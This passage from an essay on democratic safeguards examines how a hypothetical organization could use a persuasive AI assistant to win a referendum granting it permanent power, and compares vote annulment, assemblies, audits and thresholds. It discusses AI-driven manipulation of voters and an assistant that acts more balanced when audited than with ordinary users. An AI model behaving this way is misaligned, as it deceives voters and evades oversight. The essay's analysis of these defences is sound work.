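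They attribute this to a plebiscite's effect on the ruler's opponents. A huge majority leaves opponents unsure how many others share their views, even if nobody quite believes the figures. Anyone might support the ruler, or be willing to pretend to, so saying what one thinks becomes risky. Chile's underground opposition understood this in 1978, and its leaflets told people not to say yes if they meant no.

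Plebiscites also help rulers against rivals within the regime. Pinochet's 1978 vote helped him establish his authority over the rest of the junta. Franco asked Spaniards to approve a monarchy with himself in charge for the time being, which royalist officers could accept more easily than a plain endorsement of his rule. Penadés and Velasco find that coups become less likely for roughly a decade after a plebiscite.

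These are correlations, so some of the difference in survival may have other causes. Secure rulers may be more willing to call a vote, and a regime that lasts thirty years has more chances to hold one than a regime that falls after three. Penadés and Velasco partly answer the second objection by noting that plebiscites tend to come early in a regime's life.

Some rulers want to impress foreign governments too. In Swissinfo's *Voting until you get the result you want*, the political scientist David Altman describes authoritarian plebiscites as shows of strength for audiences at home and abroad. In *Plebiscitarianism Revisited*, Sanjaume-Calvet (2021) argues that even independence referendums seldom decide anything, and that their organizers often use them as leverage or as a signal. The Loop's *Statehood, referendums, and the plebiscitarian myth* classifies an independence referendum as signalling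 when one side calls it alone after the territory has broken away in practice. Crimea's referendum fits this description fairly well, since Ukraine had lost control there before the vote.

The vote mostly failed as a bid for recognition. Eleven days later, the United Nations General Assembly declared it invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. An organization that won its charter vote with a secret ballot and an honest count would have a much better chance of recognition, because foreign observers could confirm the result.

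### When the ballots are genuine

Suppose the organization behind the charter invited the Chilean opposition's observers to check its vote. They would find a complete register, private booths, no police at the door and a count that matched their own, with 52% in favour. Fraud makes the published result differ from the ballots, and intimidation makes the ballots differ from what people want. If the assistant has changed what people want, the observers would have neither difference to report. Opinion polls, which can expose a stolen election, would also agree with the result.

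Persuasive AI would also make defeats like Pinochet's less likely. The generals in Uruguay and Chile lost because they misjudged public opinion, probably because people were afraid to say what they thought. Penadés and Velasco quote the remark that Pinochet "lived in a world of make-believe". An organization whose assistant talks with most voters would know roughly how they meant to vote. It could then wait to schedule the vote until support passed 50%.

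An honest count would serve the organization worse than a rigged one in one respect. Penadés and Velasco's explanation depends on opponents not knowing how many they are, but a reliable result of 52% would show the charter's opponents that they were nearly half the country. To discourage resistance as well as win, the organization would have to persuade many more people or go back to falsifying the count.

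The secret ballot and the parallel count are worth keeping, even though neither detects persuasion, because without them an organization whose AI assistant failed to win over enough voters could still use Lucien Bonaparte's methods. Modern referendum standards already require many such protections.

Other safeguards from 1988 would do more against persuasion itself. If someone other than the organization had to set the date well in advance, the organization could not call the vote when its support peaked. This matters more if the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within weeks. Voters would also need to know, as Chileans did, what would follow a no vote. Otherwise, an assistant could win votes by making the alternative to the charter sound frightening, and nobody could check its claims against a published plan.

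The nearest equivalent to Chile's television broadcasts, which showed viewers both sides in the same programme, would be to give opponents equal time within the assistant. Whenever the assistant discussed the charter, it would have to present a case the opponents had written themselves. A leaflet or website would reach mainly people already looking for it. Even with equal time, a fixed text would counter the assistant less effectively than another AI would.

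An insider like Matthei would be harder to find. He could contradict Pinochet because he commanded an air force that Pinochet could not easily do without. An engineer who objected to the assistant's instructions could leak them, but the organization could replace her the next day, perhaps with the assistant itself. Outsiders could not make up for the lack of such an insider by themselves. Chile's opposition got its figures by sending people to watch the count, but the charter's opponents cannot watch millions of private conversations, so they would need access to the organization's records before the vote.

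## The danger of dismissing popular approval as manipulated

If the charter's opponents got hold of the organization's records, they might persuade a court to cancel the vote. But a power to cancel votes is dangerous too, because an argument meant to protect people from a ruler who shapes their opinions could give another ruler an excuse to ignore those opinions. A manipulated voter marks the ballot like any other voter, so whoever decides which votes are genuine can reject any result they dislike. They can then rule in the name of what people "really" want, and treat every protest as further evidence that the protesters were misled. They will probably be better educated than many of the people whose votes they reject, and surer of their own judgement.

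### Ruling for people's "real" selves

Isaiah Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, traces this danger to the idea of positive freedom, which means being one's own master. Negative freedom, by contrast, is a matter of how far other people leave a person alone. People speak of being slaves to their passions, which suggests that being one's own master requires a higher self to be in charge. A party or state that claims to know what this higher self wants can force people to do something and tell them they have chosen it.

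Berlin accepted that coercing people for the sake of justice or public health is sometimes right, but he objected to pretending that they had agreed. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. His objection is also a reason to be wary of idealized consent.

Vanguard parties, which claim to lead a class that does not yet understand its own interests, put this impersonation into practice. Lenin argued in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) that workers left to themselves would fight only for better wages and conditions, so socialists had to bring them revolutionary ideas from outside. Weeks after his Bolsheviks seized power in 1917, they won only about a quarter of the vote for a Constituent Assembly, and they closed it after a single sitting. Lenin reasonably complained that the largest party, the Socialist Revolutionaries,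 had split after drawing up its candidate lists, so many voters could not choose between its factions. A new election with separate lists would have solved this, but the Bolsheviks never held one. In 1921, sailors at the Kronstadt naval base complained that the soviets no longer expressed the will of workers and peasants. They demanded new elections by secret ballot, and the government sent troops to crush them.

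### Are other people so easily fooled?

People tend to think that a message will influence others more than it influences them. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. In one of his examples, from the battle of Iwo Jima, Japan used leaflets to tell Black American soldiers that it had no quarrel with them. The army withdrew the soldiers' unit the next day, though Davison knew of no sign that the leaflets had affected anyone except the unit's white officers.

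Later studies have repeatedly found the effect, but it does not show who is mistaken. People may overestimate how easily others change their minds, or underestimate how easily they change their own. In either case, a judge who feels certain that the assistant fooled the voters but could not have fooled him should not trust that feeling.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. He thinks humans evolved to check what they hear against their existing beliefs and the speaker's record and motives, because anyone who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. In his view, propaganda therefore works mainly on people already inclined to agree with it. He cites research on Nazi radio, which increased hostility to Jews where anti-Semitism was already strong but backfired where it had been weak.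 The tiny effects Kalla found in field experiments fit this view, as does Scott's account of peasants who saw through their masters' ideology.

Mercier's argument is less reassuring about AI assistants. Mercier also thinks that good arguments change minds, and in experiments AI persuaded people largely by giving them more facts than a human could. He wrote before such systems existed. Checking those facts takes time, and a voter has little reason to take that time when her vote will almost certainly not decide the result.

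The Cambridge Analytica case shows how far suspicion of manipulation can exceed the evidence. After 2016, many people believed that the firm had used psychological profiles built from Facebook data to swing the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated for three years and reported its conclusions in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020). According to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*, the regulator thought the firm might have exaggerated its claim to hold over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults. The firm's methods were mostly common, and some of its own staff doubted that they worked. Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica 'not involved' in EU referendum, finds ICO* reports that the regulator found no significant involvement by the firm in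 the Brexit referendum.

Some people then exaggerated in the other direction. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complains that supporters of Brexit presented a letter of limited scope as if it had ruled out any wrongdoing. But the regulator had fined Facebook the maximum it could, and the law firm Wiggin notes that the regulator would have acted against Cambridge Analytica's poor data practices if the company had still been trading. The investigation was about the use of personal data, which a company can take unlawfully without persuading anyone, so it could not show how many votes Cambridge Analytica had changed.

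### Romania cancels an election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an independent with pro-Russian views, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. The Polish research institute OSW (2024) puts his average in earlier polls at 5%. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a liberal, in a runoff on 8 December.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes what happened next. Romania's Constitutional Court ordered a recount after a losing candidate complained, and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports about the campaign. On 6 December, when Romanians abroad had already started voting in the runoff, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative.

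TRT World's *Romania's top court annuls presidential vote won by independent candidate* reports that the intelligence services, in the declassified reports, alleged that Russia had used thousands of social media accounts to promote Georgescu on TikTok and Telegram, which Russia denied. The court gave other reasons, which Dobrescu (2025) summarizes in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, which the intelligence reports contradicted. Material promoting him lacked the labels that electoral law requires, and social media platforms had given him preferential treatment. The court also mentioned the hidden use of AI, but most of its reasoning concerned labels, algorithms and money.

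Evidence published since then has made the case less clear. One TikTok campaign helped Georgescu, and in December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced payment for it to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The party denied meaning to help Georgescu. Nicușor Dan, who became president after the rerun, says that TikTok identified 27,000 coordinated accounts. In November 2026 he said that the annulment had nothing to do with Russian influence, according to Fakti's *Romania's presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*. He meant that the court had not relied on it. A week later he said that Georgescu had connections with Russia and had benefited from a Russian disinformation campaign, as Dumitrescu reports in *Romanian former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu had connections with Russia, president says*.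 Two years after the vote, Dan had not published the full report he had promised.

Convicting Călin Georgescu of the charges he faces would not show that anyone had manipulated his voters. He is under house arrest awaiting trial for fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Former Romanian presidency frontrunner given house arrest pending trial* (2026). Marica reports in *Bucharest Tribunal grants Călin Georgescu house arrest* that prosecutors allege a businessman was asked for €100,000 to finance the presidential campaign. Georgescu is also charged with trying to undermine the constitutional order and with promoting fascism. He denies all the charges.

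Romania held the new election in May 2025. Fakti's *Romanian court releases Calin Georgescu from custody, places him under house arrest* notes that the authorities barred Georgescu from running. George Simion, another nationalist, won the first round but lost the second to Dan by 46.4% to 53.6%.

### Was the annulment justified?

Georgescu's undeclared spending is the best argument for the annulment. Spending rules let voters know who is paying for a campaign, and a court can establish that someone broke them without guessing what voters were thinking. In Știrile ProTV's *Nicuşor Dan, despre raportul privind anularea alegerilor*, Dan argues that secretly outspending one's rivals is reason enough to annul an election. In Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections*, the court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, says it could not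 have established the violation of voters' rights any earlier. *Romania's election crisis*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, defends the annulment as the "least undemocratic way to mitigate the damage".

The hidden promotion could also have affected the result. Georgescu finished about 351,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so he would have missed the runoff if roughly one in six of his voters had stayed at home. A poll by AtlasIntel in the last days of the campaign had him at 8%, which suggests that most of his support arrived very late. But the timing doesn't explain why people chose him. They may have done so because of illegal promotion, or because they liked what he said and were tired of the main parties.

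Critics object mainly to how the court reached its decision. OSW calls the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. Lasconi, who might have won the runoff, accused the court of "trampling on democracy". Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, quoted by Brussels Signal (2025), said the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference. Georgescu complained that he had no chance to answer the accusations. The decision also kept Iohannis, who had released the documents, in office beyond the end of his term. Even the European Council on Foreign Relations says that many people see the court as politicized, because the ruling government appoints its judges.

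The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded with its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The report sets out general standards for annulling an election and does not judge the Romanian decision. Annulment should be a last resort, and the candidates affected should be able to submit evidence and arguments. A court that acts on its own initiative must explain what evidence it relies on and why the violations may have changed the result. It must not rely only on classified intelligence.

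Both sides have claimed the Commission's support. Tănăsescu says it backed her court's reasons, whereas Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* reports that the ruling breached most of the Commission's principles. The European Court of Human Rights did not settle the matter either. It rejected Georgescu's case mainly because he invoked the right to free elections, which covers elections to legislatures, and Romania's president is not part of one.

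Romania's Constitutional Court probably had a good legal reason to intervene, but it did too little to establish the facts. If the law allowed it, the judges would have done better to postpone the runoff for a few weeks, hear Georgescu, and find out who had paid for his promotion.

### Rules for challenging a result

A court should judge how the campaigners behaved, not who won. Judges could properly examine Georgescu's campaign finances, but his opinions about Russia were for voters to assess. Similarly, the Venice Commission finds it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election, but it would apply the rules on spending and transparency to online campaigns too.

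Those judging the vote can test their own fairness by imagining that the same influence had helped the other side. If the charter had lost because a rival company's assistant had spent months arguing against it, anyone who would cancel the yes vote because of the organization's assistant should also be willing to cancel the no vote. They could still insist on stricter safeguards before a yes vote takes effect, because only a yes vote is permanent, but they could not claim that only the yes voters were manipulated.

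Challengers should also have to show who did what to whom. Knowing that 27,000 accounts were coordinated does not establish who paid for them, how many voters saw their posts, or whether those voters then chose Georgescu. The Venice Commission thinks demanding proof that the result changed would be too much. It asks for evidence of violations that raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, and notes that officials can't count changed minds the way they can often count double votes.

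The standard needs to be high because even a fairly accurate court could make many mistakes. Suppose manipulation decides 5 of every 100 elections. A court detects it in 80% of those cases, but also wrongly finds it in 10% of honest elections. If the losers challenged every result, the court would rightly cancel 4 elections and wrongly cancel 9 or 10. If manipulation decided half of all elections, the same court would rightly cancel 40 and wrongly cancel 5. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for cancelling elections depends on how common decisive manipulation is, which nobody knows. The third-person effect gives some reason to expect people to overestimate how common it is.

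The body that decides should be independent of both sides. This would be difficult in the charter vote, because the existing government would lose power if the charter passed, and the country's judges might owe their posts to that government. Including judges from other countries might help, as long as their governments had no stake in the result.

Finally, a court that finds serious violations should order a new vote instead of deciding what people would otherwise have chosen. In 2016, Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential runoff because results were disclosed early and postal votes were mishandled, though it had no evidence of intentional fraud. The same two candidates ran again, and the same one won. Romania also held a new vote, but barred Georgescu, who had come first in the original one. The Venice Commission found in 2009 that most of its member states let a candidate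 run again even after that candidate's own violations had led to the annulment. Barring Georgescu may have been justified on other grounds, but it prevented voters from confirming or withdrawing their original choice.

### Influence that leaves no trace

Even under these rules, people may have some defence against manipulation that outsiders can't detect, because the person responsible may still hold plenty of evidence, such as the assistant's instructions and conversation records. If the law required the organization to preserve this evidence, a court could act when the organization destroyed it. Georgescu's declaration that he had spent nothing was suspicious in much the same way. The Venice Commission also accepts that a court may annul an election if the law itself fails to regulate important parts of the campaign.

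Some influence would still go undetected, such as the effect of years of slightly slanted answers about hospitals. Letting judges cancel votes without evidence would not solve this problem. If they can't tell manipulated votes from honest ones, they can only guess, probably according to their own politics. The organization could also exploit this power by having its assistant persuade people that foreign manipulators were behind every vote against it. Protection against this kind of influence has to be in place before the vote.

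### What a vote proves and what it decides

A vote can be poor evidence of what people want and still deserve to take effect. Someone might think that Georgescu's support came largely from hidden promotion and so showed little about Romanians' considered views. They could still believe he was entitled to his place in the runoff, because the rules gave it to him and nobody had properly shown that he had forfeited it. Losing parties often deny that the winner has a real mandate but hand over power anyway.

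Berlin's warning applies to people who overrule voters and claim to be carrying out their wishes. A critic who says only that 52% approval does not prove the organization's right to rule does not claim to know what the voters really want, and she gains no power over them, since they can ignore her.

These two things are harder to keep apart when a vote is permanent. If the charter takes full effect, the organization gains everything that a proven right to rule would have given it, however weak the evidence of that right. If a court cancels the vote, 52% of voters lose a decision that many of them may have made freely. The court could instead let the organization take office temporarily. Supporters could fairly complain that they didn't vote for this. But an election normally lets a majority choose who governs until the next election, and doesn't entitle it to take that choice away from future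 voters.

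## Approval procedures that resist manipulation

A court can't undo influence it can't detect, so much of the protection has to come from how a country asks for approval. Some procedures improve what voters know before they decide. Others require more support than one campaign can easily produce, or let people take the power back later. The organization behind the charter could probably defeat any one of these safeguards, but defeating several together would be much harder.

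### Who writes the question

A ruler who writes the ballot question can win votes through its wording and leave out the option people would prefer. In its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), the Venice Commission recommends that an impartial body approve the final wording. Voters should receive the proposal well before the vote, with either a balanced report or material from both sides. The vote should come at least four weeks after the authorities call it, and considerably later if the public has not discussed the subject.

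The question must not suggest an answer. The Venice Commission's explanatory notes rule out mentioning the presumed consequences of a vote, so the ballot could not ask people to approve "the charter, which will secure home care for all". If voters choose between several options, the status quo should be one of them.

The Code might keep the permanent charter off the ballot, because it bars proposals contrary to democracy, human rights or the rule of law. Supporters would complain that officials had decided for them. But excluding the charter would be easier to defend than annulling the result later, and officials could still allow a vote on the five-year charter.

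The Code is not binding. In April 2022, three months before a referendum on a new constitution, Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, issued a decree that gave him control over appointments to the electoral authority. The Maghreb Times' *Tunisia the organization of a credible constitutional referendum is not realistic* (2022) reports that the Venice Commission thought a credible vote was unrealistic. Two months before the vote, Tunisians had not seen the text. Saied told the Commission's members to leave the country and held the referendum anyway. Officials reported that about 95% had voted yes, on a turnout of about 30%. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had already called in 2019 for better compliance and for supervisory bodies that can impose sanctions.

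Even with a perfect information leaflet, the assistant could still influence voters, because those who find the leaflet hard to follow may well ask the assistant to explain it.

### Citizens with time to think

A citizens' assembly gives a small, randomly chosen group several days to consider one question and requires both sides to answer each other in the same room. Most voters can't spend that long, and an AI assistant that talks with each of them privately doesn't have to face an opponent.

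Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 randomly chosen members and a judge as chair. It considered the country's constitutional restrictions on abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. Members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, discussed the evidence in small groups with facilitators, and voted by secret ballot. Sixty-four percent recommended making abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposals, and in May 2018 66% of voters approved removing the ban from the constitution.

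The assembly probably did more to persuade politicians to hold the referendum than to persuade voters how to vote. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, most voters said they had long known how they would vote. Irish voters also don't approve every proposal that comes out of an assembly. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments, on family and care, with 68% and 74% voting against, after the government had departed from the wording that another assembly had recommended.

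In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, first held in 2010, about two dozen randomly chosen voters question the campaigns for and against a ballot measure for several days. They then write a one-page statement of their findings and the best arguments on each side. The state prints this statement in its official voters' pamphlet.

In the first year, 21 of 24 panellists opposed a measure that imposed longer minimum sentences on some repeat offenders. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues found in a survey experiment that people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote, probably in part because many voters never read the statement. An assembly can therefore reach a careful judgement and still have little effect on the result.

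The political scientist James Fishkin measures how deliberation changes opinions. In his "deliberative polls", a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, alternates between small-group discussions and sessions with competing experts, and answers the questionnaire again. A control group answers the questionnaire twice without deliberating. His 2019 event *America in One Room* brought 523 registered voters together for a long weekend. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%.

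These changes are larger than those in the AI persuasion experiments, so we can't judge whether to trust a change by its size. The better reason to trust Fishkin's participants is that both sides could check the briefing and answer each other. Republicans and Democrats also each moved away from positions popular in their own party, which would be odd if the organizers had been pushing everyone in one direction. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites later work by Fishkin and colleagues which found that deliberation had a lasting effect on hostility between the parties.

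A small assembly should advise voters rather than decide for them, because random selection can produce a majority that the country doesn't share. If 46% of the country favours the charter, a random group of 100 has about an 18% chance of containing a majority in favour. For a group of 523, the chance is about 3%.

An assembly is also a convenient target because the organization would need to win over only about five of 100 members, and it could give them far more attention than it could give ordinary voters. The assembly's organizers could keep members' names secret until the assembly had finished and give members ways to look things up without the assistant. They also have to control recruitment. In 2018, Irish officials discovered that a recruiter had filled seven places in the Citizens' Assembly through personal contacts, though these people joined after the abortion discussions had ended.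 Even an honest random sample would include people whose views the assistant had been shaping for years.

### Advisers and opposing AI

In *Etridge*, the House of Lords relied on independent legal advice to protect wives from their husbands' influence. A human adviser could hardly talk with every voter, but another AI system could. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasive AI might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, so the charter's opponents could have their own assistant.

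In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested whether competing messages cancel out by giving people opposing arguments about a local growth policy and a hate group's right to hold a rally. Equally strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out. When one argument was stronger, it usually prevailed, even if people had seen the weaker one more often.

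In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman then showed people the competing messages at different times. Most people gave more weight to the message they had seen last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. An adviser who visits once will therefore do little to counter an assistant that people use every day. It would be better for the opposing AI to answer in the same conversation, with the two sides in random order.

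Cancelling out only returns voters to where they started. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether opposition can also help people find the truth. Two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. This is encouraging because voters will also know less than the systems advising them. But the debaters could support their answers with verified quotations from the story, whereas no text shows how the organization will govern in thirty years.

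Two AI systems may also be unequal in ways that nobody intended. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, commenting on the *Nature* experiments, warned that AI can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'", according to Nature Asia. As a result, models spread more inaccuracies for one side than for the other, even when instructed to be truthful. Opponents who rent the organization's model would also depend on the organization, and a rival company that supplies a model instead may have its own reasons for wanting the charter to fail.

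### Inspecting and limiting the assistant

An audit would let outsiders check what the organization's assistant tells people, which otherwise only the organization can see. The organization would have to preserve its records and let independent auditors ask the assistant matching questions, once as a supporter of the charter and once as an opponent, and compare the answers. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of requests. Anthropic ran the test on its own models as well as its competitors', but a country could not leave such a test to the organization being audited.

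Auditors would also need to read real conversations. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In the same way, an assistant might be more balanced with an auditor than with a pensioner who has used it for years. A random sample of conversations, with names removed, would make it harder for an assistant to be balanced only during audits.

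Auditors would probably also need access to the model's internal workings and training data. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with this access succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk with the model, failed. This was a single exercise with a planted aim, and an organization with more at stake might hide one better.

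Since accurate claims can still mislead, auditors should also check the answers against the opponents' list of what the assistant leaves out.

Limits on campaigning address a different threat, that of one side reaching far more people than the other. The Venice Commission wants governments to stay neutral and spend no public money on the campaign. It also wants campaigns to disclose their funding, including contributions in kind, before the vote, and it accepts spending limits.

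Ireland's 1995 referendum on divorce shows why such limits must be enforced early. A week before the vote, the Supreme Court ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally by spending public money on the yes campaign. Yes won by about 9,000 votes out of more than 1.6 million. The court later refused to annul the result because nobody had proved that the spending had materially affected it.

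A ban on public spending would not affect the organization, which is private until the charter passes. Its largest contribution would be the free use of its own assistant. At the estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, winning over 5.7% of 20 million voters would be worth about $54 million to $85 million. Spending limits that didn't count the assistant's use would restrict the opponents' leaflets but not the organization's main advantage.

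Regulators could also require the assistant to write at human speed and length. In the experiments, this reduced its effect by about 30%. A similar reduction would cut the charter's gain from 5.7 points to about 4, leaving support almost exactly at 50%. But the organization could make up the difference with more conversations, and voters with honest questions would get slower and shorter answers. It seems more useful to let the assistant discuss the charter only when a voter asks, and to require it to present both sides when it does.

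### When AI runs the discussion

Enríquez and colleagues point out that assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, because facilitators, venues and participants' time are expensive. They want AI to help much larger numbers of people deliberate. This might bring the benefits of an assembly to the whole country, but it would also put an AI system in charge of the conversation meant to protect people from AI influence.

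The best-known experiment is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then rank the statements with the most predicted support and criticize the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised statement.

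The research involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms.

The same method could help the organization word its charter. A system that predicts which statements each person will endorse can look for one vague enough for everyone to accept, such as "We want secure services under responsible leadership". Farmers, pensioners and opponents of permanent rule might all agree with that, and the organization could then present their agreement as support for the charter.

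More recent trials give AI a smaller role. Enríquez found in a 2025 experiment that people took less extreme positions after a chatbot asked them to explain their own arguments, although it gave them no new information. They felt as much in control as other participants. In another 2025 study that Enríquez and colleagues cite, Braley and colleagues showed people accurate charts of what others thought, which increased agreement between supporters of different parties. Charts can also persuade people, but anyone can check them against the survey.

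Some people may gain more from this help than others. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a chapter in which Sharoff argues that public debate favours people who already know its vocabulary. AI could help others turn everyday experience into arguments. It could also present the organization's arguments as theirs, so they would need to check and approve what it writes.

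Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers agreement among positions people have already stated from AI that generates the agreement itself. They consider the second kind more dangerous because it may replace people's deliberation instead of helping it. The Habermas Machine seems to be the second kind, since it writes new statements, although they cite it as a tool for identifying agreement. The distinction is not sharp, because a system that only selects from existing comments can still steer a group by choosing which comments people see first.

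Their strongest warning is that a system that manufactures consensus through persuasion may produce agreement without the learning that makes agreement valuable and binding. They also cite Zhu and colleagues, who found that AI summaries systematically under-represent minority views and change with the order of the comments. In other experiments they cite, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as biased, even when both were equally slanted. Participants' satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a discussion was fair.

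The safeguards they propose include making AI help optional, offering people several options instead of one recommendation, and having humans check what the AI writes. For the charter, the most important requirement would be that the organization's own AI not run the discussion. The organizers should also keep the original comments so that the losing side can check whether the summary left out its views.

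### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold protects against a shift in opinion just large enough to win a simple majority. In the earlier calculation, the assistant had one open conversation with each of half the charter's opponents and won over 21% of those it talked to, which raised support from 46% to 51.7%. If it talked with every opponent and persuaded the same share, support would reach 57.3%, still below a 60% threshold. To reach 60%, it would have to win over about 26% of all opponents.

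That margin is not very large. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after discussing it with AI. At that rate, support for the charter would reach 72%. The 48% figure exaggerates the AI's influence because it includes people who would have changed their answer anyway. On the other hand, Vargiu and Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that a chatbot moved opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure by more than ten points, more than it moved views of presidential candidates. But people may like a proposal more without deciding to vote for it, as the American experiment suggested.

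The organization could also try to keep its opponents at home, as Cambridge Analytica tried with some young voters in Trinidad. Once it had raised support to 57.3%, it would reach 60% of the votes cast if opponents making up about 4.5% of all voters stayed away. A rule that also requires yes votes from a fixed share of all registered voters would prevent this. The Venice Commission generally advises against such rules, but accepts them, along with special majorities, for matters of fundamental constitutional importance.

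Thresholds also block honest majorities. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 randomly chosen citizens proposed a new voting system in 2004. The government required 60% of the vote in a 2005 referendum, and the proposal failed with 57.7%. In 1979, 51.6% of Scottish voters supported a devolved assembly but did not get one, because they made up only 33% of the electorate and the law required 40%. Supporters complained that dead people still on the register counted against them.

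The Conservative, a right-wing European outlet, argues that parties which win majorities in two elections have earned the right to change a constitution. This is reasonable for a change that the next majority can reverse, but it is a poor argument for letting 52% approve permanent authority, which later majorities could not undo. A country could therefore require 60% to grant the organization power and a simple majority to take it away. If removal also took 60%, the organization could keep ruling with just over 40% support.

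### Voting twice

If much of a persuasive effect fades within a month, a second vote held later can show whether people still want what they approved. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* explains that Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice with identical wording, with a general election in between, to leave time for reflection.

Sweden has just made the rule stricter. From 1 April 2027, an amendment will need the votes of at least half of all members the first time and two-thirds the second time, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026). Another Riksdag document says that the first decision must normally come at least four months before election day. ConstitutionNet objects that the two-thirds requirement also makes minor technical changes harder.

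Suppose the charter wins its first vote with 51.7%. If a third of the 5.7-point gain remains when people vote again, support will be 47.9% and the charter will fail. If only 14% remains, as in the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, support will be 46.8%.

But the organization could repeat the conversations just before the second vote. If half of the opponents had another one, and 21% of that half switched, support would rise from 47.9% to 53.4%.

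| Situation | Support | Simple majority | 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the opponents have one conversation | 51.7% | Passes | Fails |
| Every opponent has one conversation | 57.3% | Passes | Fails |
| Second vote, with a third of the first gain left | 47.9% | Fails | Fails |
| Second vote, after new conversations with half of the opponents | 53.4% | Passes | Fails |
| Every opponent has one conversation and 48% switch | 71.9% | Passes | Passes |

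A second vote therefore needs a quiet period beforehand, during which the assistant refers questions about the charter to the independent information. Auditors would have to check that it does. The organization should also have no authority between the votes, or it would already hold power while campaigning in the second.

Repeating a vote also makes it harder for an honest majority to win, but it cuts an unpopular charter's chance of a lucky win by a much larger proportion. Suppose that support for a popular charter averages 52% and varies from month to month with a standard deviation of two points. The charter has an 84% chance of winning one vote and a 71% chance of winning two that are far enough apart to be independent. If support averages 48% instead, the chance of winning falls from 16% with one vote to 2.5% with two.

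British Columbia voted again on the same proposed system in 2009, and support fell from 57.7% to 39%. We cannot tell from this which vote was better. The public had four more years to think about the proposal, but the campaigns and the political situation had changed too.

Sweden's recent constitutional amendments show two ways that voting twice can fall short. The Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) gives the dates of the two votes as 20 May and 11 November, less than six months apart. Members also had to accept or reject all three subjects together, according to Albeu's *Sweden enshrines the right to abortion in its constitution*. The Left Party and the Greens voted against the package although they supported the right to abortion. The Venice Commission's rules for referendums would probably forbid combining these subjects,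 because they require an intrinsic connection between the parts of a question.

Swedish voters elect a parliament rather than vote on the amendment itself, so someone who cares mostly about taxes may choose a party despite its view of the constitution. Voters should vote on the charter directly both times, and crop insurance should be a separate question from permanent authority.

### Expiry and withdrawal

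Thresholds and second votes can't protect people from a ruler who turns bad later, or from influence that doesn't fade. An expiry date ends the ruler's authority unless people renew it, so the ruler has to win approval again even if opponents don't organize. A power of withdrawal lets people end that authority sooner.

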